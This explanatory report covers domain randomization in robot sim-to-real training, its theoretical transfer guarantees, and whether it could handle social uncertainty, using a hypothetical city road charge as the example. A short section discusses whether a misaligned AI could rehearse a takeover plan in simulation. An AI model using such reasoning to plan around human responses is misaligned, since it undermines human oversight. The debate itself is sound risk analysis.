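# Whether domain randomization can extend from physical parameters to social and institutional uncertainty

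## Domain randomization and the question of social uncertainty

Domain randomization is a way of training a machine in simulation so that what it learns still works outside the simulation. Engineers build a computer model of a task and train the machine on many versions of it, randomly varying the quantities they are unsure of. The method comes from robotics, where the uncertain quantities are physical, such as the grip of a floor, the weight of a tool or the lag of a motor. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes the method's best-known product, a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube after training entirely in simulation. It is much less clear whether the method can also handle uncertainty about what people, organizations and courts will do.

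A simulator is a computer model that returns the consequences of actions, and its parameters are the settings that users can change. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. In a robot, it is usually a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands. Laws and government programmes are always called "public policy" here.

### Why training in simulation goes wrong

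Training physical robots is slow and expensive. In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe the cost of gathering enough data on real machines as prohibitive. A simulator produces data quickly and without breaking anything, and current simulators can run thousands of robots at once.

Every simulator is wrong somewhere. Friction, for example, is hard to model, and simulators often have too little of it. A policy trained in such a simulator may send commands too weak to start the real robot moving. Training can also settle on a policy that scores well only because of an error in the simulator, since nothing in the training process distinguishes such a policy from one that would work on the real robot.

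*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the difference between the simulated world and the real one from the difference in a given policy's performance between them. Engineers often conflate the two. From here on, "sim-to-real gap" refers to the second, the loss in performance when a policy trained in simulation is used in the real world, because that is what matters to the policy's users. This gap can be small even when the simulator is inaccurate. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, an exact copy of reality is unachievable, and it is also unnecessary if the policy is robust to the differences.

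Engineers can measure the real system more carefully and correct the simulator, or they can accept that some values will stay uncertain and use domain randomization to train a policy that copes with all the plausible ones. Most projects do some of both.

### The procedure

The first step is to list the uncertain quantities. Muratore and colleagues advise starting with the few that matter for the task. For example, the mass of an idealized rolling ball does not affect its motion, but the length of a pendulum is crucial to balancing it. A short list also saves computing time, because the time needed to estimate average performance grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

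Next, engineers give each quantity a range. *CrossBFM* (2026), a study of controllers for humanoid robots, varies the friction under the feet from 0.3 to 1.2, the strength of the motors from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal value, and the mass added at the pelvis from -3 to +3 kilograms. *Mana* (2026), a study of robot hands that use tools, varies mass by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2 and friction by a wider factor of 0.5 to 1.5, so that the policy does not overfit to one kind of surface. Engineers use their knowledge to choose these ranges, and can express doubt about a friction measurement as an interval.

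The third step is training over random draws. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual version. At the start of each practice run, or episode, the computer draws a value for every parameter, with all values in a range equally likely. The policy acts in a simulator running with those values, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy according to how well it did. The values normally stay fixed within an episode. Muratore and colleagues explain why with the example of a stack of cubes. If the size of each cube changed at every moment while its position stayed the same, the cubes would drift apart or pass into each other, and the policy would train on motion that no real stack shows. In Mehta and colleagues' account, the reward, which defines success, also stays fixed, though randomization may change nearly everything else about the task.

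Finally, researchers deploy the policy on the real system, often with no further training. They hope the policy will treat reality as "just another variation", as Mehta and colleagues put it.

### The objective

In symbols, the method looks for the policy

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,J(\pi,\xi)\,\big]$$

where

$$J(\pi,\xi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

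Here π is a policy and ξ is one complete set of parameter values, such as a friction of 0.7 and 1.2 kilograms of extra mass. The distribution p(ξ) gives the probability of drawing each set. J(π, ξ) is the policy's average score in a world with those values. The score is the sum of the rewards r that the policy collects for taking action a in state s at each time step t, over an episode of T steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average score across worlds drawn from p(ξ). Muratore and colleagues give this formula for robots in general, and engineers still use it in much the same form, as in *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

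The engineer's opinion of which floors are likely can change which policy has the best average score, even if the robot and the floor stay the same. Suppose friction can be low, medium or high, and a fast policy scores 2, 10 and 2 in the three worlds, while a careful one scores 6, 7 and 6. If the three worlds are equally likely, the careful policy wins with an average of about 6.3 against 4.7. If medium friction has a probability of 80 percent and the other two have 10 percent each, the fast policy wins with an average of 8.4 against 6.8.

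Because training optimizes average performance, a policy can also do well overall but badly in part of the range. Mehta and colleagues saw this with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20. A policy trained on uniform draws from the whole range still failed with the weaker engines, which make landing harder.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that very wide ranges can make a policy overly cautious even on the normal robot, because a policy that has to cope with widely different worlds tends to favour actions that are safe in all of them. Very wide ranges can also make training needlessly hard, and they guarantee nothing about systems that fall outside them. Randomization helps when the real system lies within or near the simulated variations. This report calls that condition coverage, and most of the argument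 about social uncertainty is about coverage.

### What a social parameter would look like

In the formula, ξ can be any list of numbers that a simulator accepts, whether or not they describe physical parameters, and researchers have already used the method outside robotics. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other programs. It replaces sensor noise with garbled text, faulty motors with temporary failures of the called programs, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools.

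A hypothetical city wants to charge drivers for entering its centre. Its planners have a simulator of traffic, revenue and approvals, but are unsure what share of drivers will pay, how many days the national transport agency will take to approve the scheme, and whether a court will block it. The table lists these uncertainties alongside two parameters of a real robot. The social ranges are made up for illustration.

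| Parameter | Range | Origin of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction under the robot's feet | 0.3 to 1.2 | *CrossBFM* |
| Delay before a motor responds | 0 to 4 simulation steps | *CrossBFM* |
| Share of drivers who pay the charge | 60 to 95 percent | illustration |
| Days until the agency decides | 60 to 400 | illustration |
| Chance that a court blocks the charge | 5 to 40 percent | illustration |

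On paper, physical and social parameters look alike. A training algorithm can treat an agency's delay the same way it treats a motor's, as a number that varies between runs. In one run, the simulator might draw 72 percent compliance, 310 days for the agency to act and a 20 percent chance that a court blocks the plan. It would then decide the court case at random, using that 20 percent chance. The policy, here a rule for when to announce, spend, wait or compromise, would have to do as well as it could under those conditions. After enough runs, the planners would have a rule that does well on average across the whole set of simulated conditions.

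The analogy between physical and social parameters is incomplete. An engineer can measure the friction between a robot's foot and the floor, but nobody can measure the chance that a court will block this particular charge, because the case happens only once. The share of drivers who pay depends on many separate decisions, each of which may change next month, whereas the usual procedure holds a parameter fixed for a whole episode. A modeller could draw a rate of drift instead, which would add one more parameter. The quantities are also related. A charge that many drivers refuse to pay is probably one that somebody will challenge in court, so independent draws would produce too many unlikely combinations. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends building such dependencies into the ranges for robots too, but there the engineer can often derive them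 from mechanics.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Everything so far assumes that the planners know which quantities they are uncertain about. This is parametric uncertainty, in which the model includes a quantity but its value is unknown. The standard physical example is the friction of a floor, and a social example is the share of drivers who will pay. Domain randomization is designed for this kind of uncertainty.

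Structural uncertainty means not knowing which quantities, actors or causal links the model should contain. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, though real frames bend and vibrate under load. Simulators also rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under heavy demand and weakens the motors. Randomizing friction does not add a battery to a simulator that lacks one. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that fitting parameters to data may not work when the simulator makes a fundamentally wrong assumption, such as treating a soft body as rigid. Similarly, the city's planners may have left out the court, or a neighbouring town that opens free car parks just outside the boundary.

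Structural uncertainty can become parametric. Once somebody thinks of the court, the planners can add it with a probability anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. But they cannot draw values for an actor nobody has thought of. Much therefore depends on how many of the important actors and links a modeller can list in advance, and on whether randomizing those gives any protection against the rest.

The remaining kind is the response to the plan, a change in how people or institutions behave because a plan was adopted or became known. Purely physical systems have no real equivalent, since a floor's friction does not depend on whether a robot is expected. The closest mechanical case is wear, where a robot's gait gradually loosens its joints and so changes the machine the policy controls. Pedestrians are a truer example, because those who learn that a delivery robot always brakes may start stepping in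 front of it. Simulators handle this poorly. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, they typically represent humans as simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy may come to depend on those wrong assumptions.

In the city's case, drivers might respond by registering their cars at exempt addresses, or an opposition party might campaign against the charge. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) credits Herbie Bradley with the point that, on a larger scale, the mix of tasks in an economy may shift as businesses adopt AI systems, so that a system built for the old tasks faces different ones.

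This kind of uncertainty is awkward to fit into the formula because the distribution p(ξ) is the same whichever policy the method is evaluating. If the modeller assumes that 60 to 95 percent of drivers pay, that range applies to a gentle scheme and a harsh one alike. To allow for a response, the modeller must either let the distribution depend on the policy or add a rule for people's reactions to the simulator, with its own parameters. Both are possible in principle, but they require knowing roughly how people would react to plans that nobody has yet tried.

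### Why the question is asked

Anyone who plans with models has reason to ask whether uncertainty about people and institutions can be expressed as ranges in this way, and whether plans rehearsed over those ranges work in practice. The question has become pressing in the debate about risks from advanced AI, particularly misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Some writers expect such a system's early plans to fail visibly because it would lack experience of the social world. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that a takeover plan depends on human responses that are inherently unpredictable, and that the experiments needed to learn about them would risk exposing the plotter. Reed thinks simulation cannot supply the missing experience, because much of the relevant information about people's preferences does not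 exist until they act on them.

Others answer that an AI could do much of its learning in advance. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that better thinking can replace many real tests. They cite AIs that learned to pilot robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. They add that a capable reasoner could build something that works under any of its ten best guesses about an unknown.

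## Robot experiments: what made transfer work

Robots trained entirely in simulation are the best evidence that simulated practice can replace real experience. But their engineers still relied on the real robots to set up the simulator and to find out which control policies worked. The extent of that reliance matters because people who plan public policy rarely have anything comparable.

### From noisy simulators to a robot hand

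The idea behind domain randomization predates the term. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex designed robot controllers by artificial evolution, which means testing many candidates, keeping the best and altering them at random. A single run could take hundreds of thousands of tests, far too many for a real robot. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator of a small two-wheeled robot from measured values to study the effect of noise. The real robot behaved most like the simulated one when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

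Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, set out sufficient conditions for a controller to transfer from simulation to a real robot. The designer must know which few features the task depends on, model only those, and vary everything else at random from trial to trial, so that a controller relying on anything else fails in simulation. Controllers from such simulators could steer a real robot towards a triangle rather than a square under very noisy conditions.

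Two decades later, researchers applied the same idea to neural networks. In 2016 Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to fly by camera without using real images. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained a network on randomized synthetic images, and it was able to locate real objects. In 2018 Peng and colleagues randomized dynamics, the quantities such as mass and friction that determine how things move.

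That same year, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI combined randomized appearance and randomized physics in one system. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how they trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another. They counted how many targets in a row the hand reached before it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or got to 50. They tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand.

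The hand averaged 18.8 targets with every kind of randomization switched on and 1.1 with none. The team also trained policies with one group of randomizations missing. Without random physics, such as friction and mass, the average was 3.5. It was also 3.5 without the effects that the team had added by hand because the physics software lacked them, including motor slack, delays, lost sensor readings and small random pushes on the block. With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that it reached in three years without it.

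### Automatic domain randomization

Andrychowicz and colleagues chose their randomization ranges by hand. For its Rubik's cube project, OpenAI instead used automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that widens the ranges as the policy improves.

1. Every range starts as a single point. For the control policy, these points are based on values calibrated on the real robot.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter at random and sets it to the lower or upper edge of its current range. It draws all the other parameters from their own ranges as usual.
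3. It runs the policy in that simulated world and records the number of successes.
4. After 240 results for the same edge, it takes their average. If the average is at least 20 successes, it moves the edge outwards by a small fixed step. If the average is 10 or fewer, it moves the edge inwards.
5. It repeats this for as long as training lasts. About half the runs test an edge, and the rest draw every parameter from its range. The policy trains on both.

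Each step moves the edge of the range for cube size by only about 0.3 percent, and the edge for sliding friction by about 2 percent. But by the end of training, months later, the ranges were so wide that the simulated cube could measure from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across, and gravity could be from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

OpenAI varied gravity in training even though nobody there was unsure of its value. Usually, a randomization range expresses what the engineer believes about the real system. In OpenAI's procedure, the range depends on how much variation the policy can handle, and the engineer's beliefs supply only the starting point. This could help with social parameters, because planners who cannot say how likely 60 percent compliance is could still keep lowering compliance until their rule stops working. However, they would first have to think of compliance as a parameter.

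OpenAI measured the overall breadth of the ranges with

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

where d is the number of parameters and φᴸ and φᴴ are the lower and upper edges of each range, in the algorithm's internal units. This is the average logarithm of the widths. On the block task, the manual ranges scored at most -0.348 and the widest automatic ones 0.393, so the automatic ranges were typically at least twice as wide.

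Training was also faster when the ranges started narrow and grew. Policies that OpenAI trained from scratch on fixed ranges improved more slowly, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took.

### Results on the block and the cube

OpenAI first returned to the block task, again with ten real trials per policy. The table shows the number of targets reached in a row, with a maximum of 50.

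| Policy | Ranges | Mean in simulation | Mean on the robot | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as tested in 2018 | manual | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | manual | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, about 14 days of training | manual | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, about 14 days of training | automatic | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Policy with the longest training | automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

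The two 14-day policies make the fairest comparison, because they differed only in their ranges. The policy trained on the manual ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, at 42.5 against 40.5, but far lower on the robot, at 2.7 against 13.3. The simulated test drew its worlds from the manual ranges, so it favoured the policy trained on them, and the engineers could not have worked out from the simulated scores which policy to deploy.

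The jump from 2.7 to 32.0 is larger but harder to interpret, because the best policy also had much more training on more computers. The sample is also small. In ten trials, the best policy reached the maximum of 50 four times and stopped at 13 or fewer another four times.

The Rubik's cube was harder. Existing software supplied the sequence of moves, and the hand carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. Solving a full scramble took 43 successful moves, and OpenAI counted 22 as half. The hand averaged 1.8 successful moves with manually set randomization ranges and 3.8 with automatically set ranges and the same amount of training. The best policy, after months of further training, averaged 26.8. It completed half the scramble in six of its ten trials and the full scramble in two, which is the source of the widely quoted 60 and 20 percent success rates.

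Those figures come from a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the same policy averaged 12.8 successes, completed half the scramble in two trials and never completed all of it.

Randomization had a larger effect on the vision model, the network that estimates the cube's position and orientation from camera images. Without randomized images, the model's average orientation error was 3.95 degrees in simulation but 128.83 degrees on real images, too large for the model to be useful. Manual randomization raised the error in simulation to 6.52 degrees but cut it to 7.81 degrees on real images. Automatically set ranges reduced the real-image error slightly further, to 7.48 degrees.

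### What the real robot contributed

The second row of the table shows that such results may not last. When OpenAI ran the unchanged 2018 policy on the hand as it was in 2019, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.0. In the meantime, the team had put more rubber on the fingertips, changed a wrist pulley and replaced the parts that keep the tendons tight. A person would still have seen the same hand doing the same task. OpenAI attributes the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulator.

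The 2018 ranges had worked because people had fitted them to a particular machine. OpenAI describes months of manual tuning, in which engineers adjusted the randomization, tried the result on the robot and adjusted again. When OpenAI trained a new policy on the old ranges without repeating that work, the policy failed, as the third row of the table shows.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also used the real robot to calibrate the simulator, fitting 264 values in the model of the hand to a few minutes of recorded finger movements. They found that the randomization ranges had to be wide but centred on realistic values. They sometimes removed the policy's access to things they could not model well. For example, they left the hand's touch-sensor readings out of the policy's inputs because those readings also varied with air pressure and temperature.

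For its 2019 project, OpenAI compared the movements of the real and simulated hands and found that some simulated joints wrongly moved together, whereas a real finger bends at one joint before the next. After the team added tendons and pulleys to the model and recalibrated it, the real hand's average number of face rotations on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3. Part of this work was repairing a structural error, which engineers found by looking at the robot. In a similar repair, the team bevelled the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, as on a real cube, to stop them from jamming.

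"Trained only in simulation" accurately describes the policy's training data, but the project also depended on real measurements and repeated real tests. The city that wants to charge drivers has no equivalent of ten trials per policy. It may have traffic counts and the experience of other cities, which can help set ranges, but it cannot introduce the charge, watch it fail and try again the next morning under the same conditions. Automatic widening removes some of the need for tuning, but it does not replace the comparison with reality that exposed the missing tendons.

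### Learning while acting

The policies for the hand had memory, which they used to infer their situation from what had happened so far. In the 2018 experiments, the block policy with memory averaged 18.8 targets on the robot, compared with 4.7 for a version without it. Without randomization, the two kinds of policy did equally well in simulation, so memory seems to help when there are many possible worlds to tell apart. Memory is also central to the theorems on transfer.

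OpenAI tested this more closely in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the policy's memory or suddenly changed the physics partway through, the next flip took longer and then the times fell again. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the hand never fully recovered its earlier performance.

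The memory also contained information about the surroundings. OpenAI trained a small separate network to predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start the predictions were close to chance, but within seconds more than 80 percent were correct. Predictions about the cube's mass were correct only 50 to 60 percent of the time, perhaps because mass mattered less to the task. On the block task, policies trained on wider ranges held more information about size, with prediction accuracy rising from 68 to 83 percent.

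The policy treats the first few seconds as a test and adjusts, rather than relying on one cautious set of movements that suits every cube. But OpenAI found that the hand was much more likely to fail during its first moves, when it had to handle the cube while learning about it.

A social policy could use memory to adapt in the same way, but only to unknowns that planners can observe while there is still time to act. In the city's case, planners would learn within weeks what share of drivers were paying, and could change their approach. The court, however, rules only once, perhaps after the money is spent, so planners would have no early rulings to learn from.

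### Disturbances that nobody had modelled

OpenAI also interfered with the real hand while it handled the cube. Researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. Training had included none of these disturbances. The hand could still make several face rotations and flips under each one, though it did not perform at its best.

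These demonstrations are directly relevant to structural uncertainty, but unfortunately OpenAI did not count successes and failures. They are also milder tests than they appear, because a glove changes friction and finger shape, both of which training had varied, and tied fingers restrict movement in a way similar to stiff or weak joints. The hand may have coped because the effects of these changes were similar to those it had encountered in training.

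One part of the training deliberately exploited that possibility. OpenAI recognized that automatic widening could not help with effects that were missing from the simulator, since there was no parameter to widen. It therefore added disturbances generated by random neural networks. At the start of each episode, the computer created a network with random weights and kept it fixed until the episode ended. The network took in the positions of the fingertips and the cube and produced motor commands of its own, which the simulator mixed with those of the policy:

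$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the random network interferes. The team also disturbed each piece of the cube with forces and twists, and a second number set their strength. Automatic domain randomization adjusted both numbers, as it did the other parameters.

The random networks distorted the physics in a consistent but arbitrary way that differed in every episode. A hand might drift to the left whenever the cube tilted, though no engineer had specified that effect. OpenAI also tried networks trained to make the policy fail, and found that the random ones worked better. It believes that varied distortions help more than ones designed to defeat the policy. It made that comparison between simulators, so how much the random networks contributed on the real hand is unknown.

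This is the closest the robot experiments come to protecting a policy against causes that nobody has listed. It is plausible for a robot hand because almost anything the engineers have overlooked must eventually affect the forces on the cube or how the fingers move. Some overlooked social causes are similar. If a neighbouring town opens free car parks, the city's simulator could represent the effect as an unexplained fall in traffic and revenue, even if its designers had never thought of car parks. A court that cancels the charge is more like a broken joint, because it removes one of the planner's possible actions. A modeller could also remove actions at random, but only after realizing that somebody might take them away.

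Even in robotics, randomization did not protect against every gap between simulation and reality. Andrychowicz and colleagues applied random forces in training, but on the real hand they still saw the edge of an object catch in a screw hole, which the simulator did not include. They also tried a ball and never managed more than a few rotations in a row. They suggest that they had failed to randomize anything related to rolling, or that rolling objects are more sensitive to small imperfections such as the screw holes.

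### Robot practice in 2025 and 2026

Domain randomization remains a routine part of robot training. *FADA* (2026), a study of humanoid control, describes it as standard for walking and whole-body movement. *AdaptManip* (2026) is a typical example, in which a humanoid robot lifts and delivers boxes. Training randomized the robot's mass, ground friction and outside pushes, along with the weight, size and balance of the box. Each main policy trained for about a day on one graphics processor, compared with months on 64 for OpenAI's cube policy, and then ran on the robot without further tuning.

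Older problems with domain randomization persist. *Point Bridge* (2026) notes that choosing effective ranges often takes careful tuning and a lot of human effort, and *FADA* still lists excessive caution among the drawbacks of broad ranges.

The main change is that engineers now use real data more explicitly. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes the most advanced adaptive methods as those that use real data to guide the simulation during training. Other methods train on simulated and real examples together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that this mixture raised average success from 45 to 83 percent across six real tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid.

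A small experiment suggests why measurement is so valuable. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) used one simulated pendulum as a stand-in for a real robot and hid its mass and length from training. They compared policies trained on wide ranges with policies trained on estimates from a few measured runs. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better. A policy that assumed the wrong mass and length scored -771, while one trained on estimates from ten measured runs scored -344. A policy trained without measurements on a wide range that included the true values scored -749, hardly better than the wrong guess.

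Training a single policy to cover every plausible pendulum therefore produced mediocre performance on the actual one. Rizvi and Tomar mention no memory in their policies, which may be part of the explanation. They acknowledge that the policy with the widest ranges may also have needed more training. Their test was an easy case for measurement because the simulator had the right equations and only two numbers were missing. They expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator's structure is wrong. That is the more likely situation with social models, where measurement is also harder.

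Some tasks give a robot no time to learn from experience. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to catch a ball on a flat plate, where it must react within milliseconds. They simulated up to 200 balls at once, instead of the one per episode used in ordinary domain randomization. Each ball had its own size, friction and bounce, and the arm had to choose a single movement for all of them, with the reward averaged over the balls. On the real arm, this policy caught 41 of 60 balls, while a policy trained on one ball at a time caught 8. The only adjustment they made on the real robot was to match the arm's controller settings to the simulator.

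This is closer to the position of a planner who must commit before learning much. Ren and colleagues explain that their method suits catching because the plate absorbs energy, which keeps the balls' paths from spreading too far apart. In throwing, small differences grow quickly, and there may be no single movement that suits all the objects. A plan for a city could face either situation, depending on whether early differences in public reaction fade or grow.

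Robot experiments have begun to randomize human behavior too. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains a memory-based assistant for remotely controlled robots with a simulated human operator who makes random errors. This is a more limited form of the partner randomization used in cooperative games. The designers still chose to vary these errors, a limit that *Physical AI* also notes for automatic domain randomization.

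## Mathematical conditions for transfer

Robot experiments can show that transfer happened in a particular case, but not what it depended on. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial answer for an idealized version of the problem. It proves that, under certain conditions, a policy trained only in simulation comes close to the best possible policy for the real world, and that such a policy can fail badly when some of those conditions are missing.

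### The model

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds. Each world is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated decisions. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. The worlds have the same states, actions and rewards but different probabilities, for example because the floor has more friction in one world than in another. One of the worlds is the real one, but nobody knows which.

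An episode lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H. Training draws a world for each episode in the usual way, with all worlds equally likely, and Chen and colleagues assume that it finds the policy with the best average score. They measure that policy by

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

where the last term is the total reward that policy π can expect in the real world over H steps, and the first is what the best policy for the real world could expect. This gap is a form of regret. It compares the trained policy with the best plan for the real world, rather than with the policy's own score in simulation.

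### How much the policy can lose

The most favourable case is a finite set of M worlds in which every pair is distinguishable. This means that for any two worlds there is at least one state and action where the probabilities of what happens next differ by a total of at least δ. The loss is then at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{D\,M^{3}\log(MH)\,\log^{2}(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^{4}}\right)$$

where O(·) means "at most a constant times", S is the number of states, and D is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H, which is very slow. In effect, the policy spends a limited time finding out which world it is in and loses almost nothing afterwards. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the proof so that the loss grows only with the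 logarithm itself.

If some of the M worlds may be almost identical, the bound is

$$O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}\right).$$

For an infinite set, such as all values of friction between 0.3 and 1.2, it is

$$O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d\,H\log(H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu_{\varepsilon}} + L\varepsilon\right).$$

Here d and 𝒩 measure how complicated the set is, ν_ε is the probability of drawing a world within distance ε of the real one, and L measures how sharply results change with that distance.

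In both cases the loss grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. A loss of exactly √H would be 10 points out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and 100 out of a possible 10,000 over 10,000 steps. Better training cannot remove this loss entirely. Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy there is some set of M worlds in which it loses at least on the order of √(DMH).

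The bounds are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting performance. With ten worlds, an average of five steps to get from any state to any other, and a hidden constant of 1, the second bound falls below the trivial limit of H only after about 380,000 steps. A robot that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in under 11 hours, while a city that makes one decision a week would need more than 7,000 years. Actual losses may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee for plans with only a few dozen decisions.

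### How a good average protects the real world

The proof shows why a policy chosen for its average score should do well in one particular world. Suppose some rule loses at most C points in each of the M worlds, so its average loss is at most C. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all the worlds add up to at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, the trained policy loses at most MC in the real world, even if all its losses fall there.

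Chen and colleagues then construct such a rule. When the worlds are distinguishable, it visits and tests the states where they differ, eliminates the unlikely worlds, and follows the best policy for the one that remains. The trained policy need not work this way, since it only has to do as well on average.

### The real world is in the set

Everything above assumes that one of the simulated worlds matches the real one exactly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes this strict form of coverage as the aim of domain randomization. For a city, at least one simulated version must include every actor who matters and how each would react, but social models may well omit some of them.

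Fickinger and colleagues also consider what happens when the real world is outside the set. They bound the loss by

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathrm{Gap}_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + 2H^{2}\Delta$$

where Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real probabilities of what happens next and those in the fitted simulator. (The theorem as printed has 4 in place of 2, but the proof gives 2.) Because of the H², small errors use up the guarantee quickly. Over 100 steps, the extra term exceeds the maximum possible loss of 100 once Δ is above half a percentage point.

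Even a very accurate simulator may not be enough when a plan has to stay within a strict limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example in which the trained policy is unsafe however closely the simulated worlds match reality. In one version, a rewarding action leads to a harmful state 51 percent of the time in every simulated world, and a less rewarding action does so 50 percent of the time. The real probabilities are one percentage point higher, at 52 and 51 percent. If the limit is 51 percent, training chooses the more rewarding action, which meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. The less rewarding action would have met the limit in both. An error of one point hardly affects an average score, but it can put a city over a legal limit on its debt.

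To address this, As and colleagues penalize the policy for entering situations in which the simulator may be wrong. They prove that the policy stays safe if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the simulator's real error. Since nobody can measure that error in advance, they estimate it from how much the randomized simulators' predictions of what happens next differ. On two real robots, the resulting policies stayed within their safety limits. However, the estimate is only justified if reality is close to the simulated worlds. If every simulator leaves out the court, for example, the differences between their predictions won't reflect uncertainty about what the court will do.

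### Mistakes are reversible

Chen and colleagues require that a policy can reach every state from every other state in an average time of at most D. They prove that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

For example, suppose a planner must start by going left or right. In one world, going left is fatal, so the planner earns nothing from then on, while going right earns a point at each of 100 steps. In the other world, the outcomes are reversed. The two worlds are equally likely and look the same until the planner moves, so any rule for choosing has a 50 percent chance of being fatal. The average score is therefore 50, compared with 100 for a planner that knows which world it is in. The average loss is 50 points over 100 steps and would be 500 over 1,000 steps.

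Coverage is perfect in this example, since the real world is one of only two in the simulator and each has a probability of one half. Neither more training nor memory would help, because the planner learns which world it is in too late. Chen and colleagues' version has M possible first moves, only one of which is safe. When M is ten, the average loss over 100 steps is 90. Only information from the real world before the first move could reduce this loss.

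Slow recovery also matters, because D multiplies every upper bound. OpenAI's robot hand did not strictly meet the condition, since dropping the cube ended the trial. It often succeeded anyway, so the condition is sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary for success. A city can usually adjust how much it charges drivers, but it may be unable to try again if voters replace the council or a court rules that the city has no power to charge them.

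### The policy has memory, and something to learn from

In a single known world, the best policy needs only the current state. When the world is unknown, the best policy also uses past results. Suppose the planner in the example loses only one point for choosing the wrong direction, and makes the same choice 100 times. If it remembers results, it can try one direction and choose correctly from then on, losing at most one point. Without memory, it loses 50 points on average across the two worlds, whether it always goes left or flips a coin, because it can't learn from earlier choices.

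Chen and colleagues conclude that their guarantee requires both randomization and memory, which fits the finding that the robot hand performed much better with memory. The corresponding requirement for a city is that officials monitor the results and have the authority to change the plan.

How fast a policy can learn depends on how different the worlds are. The first bound has δ⁴ in the denominator, so halving the difference between worlds multiplies that part of the bound by 16. When worlds are very similar, the policy may never identify which one it is in, but a mistake also loses fewer points. Suppose the wrong action loses ε points per step. Never identifying the world loses εH points over H steps. Identifying it takes roughly 1/ε² steps, which loses about 1/ε points. The policy can take whichever loss is smaller, so the worst case is where the two are equal, at ε = 1/√H. Both losses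 are then √H, which explains the square root in the bounds. Over 100 steps, the hardest worlds are those in which the wrong action loses about a tenth of a point each time.

In social terms, the early results of a plan must differ noticeably between the situations that call for different decisions.

### Similar worlds give similar results

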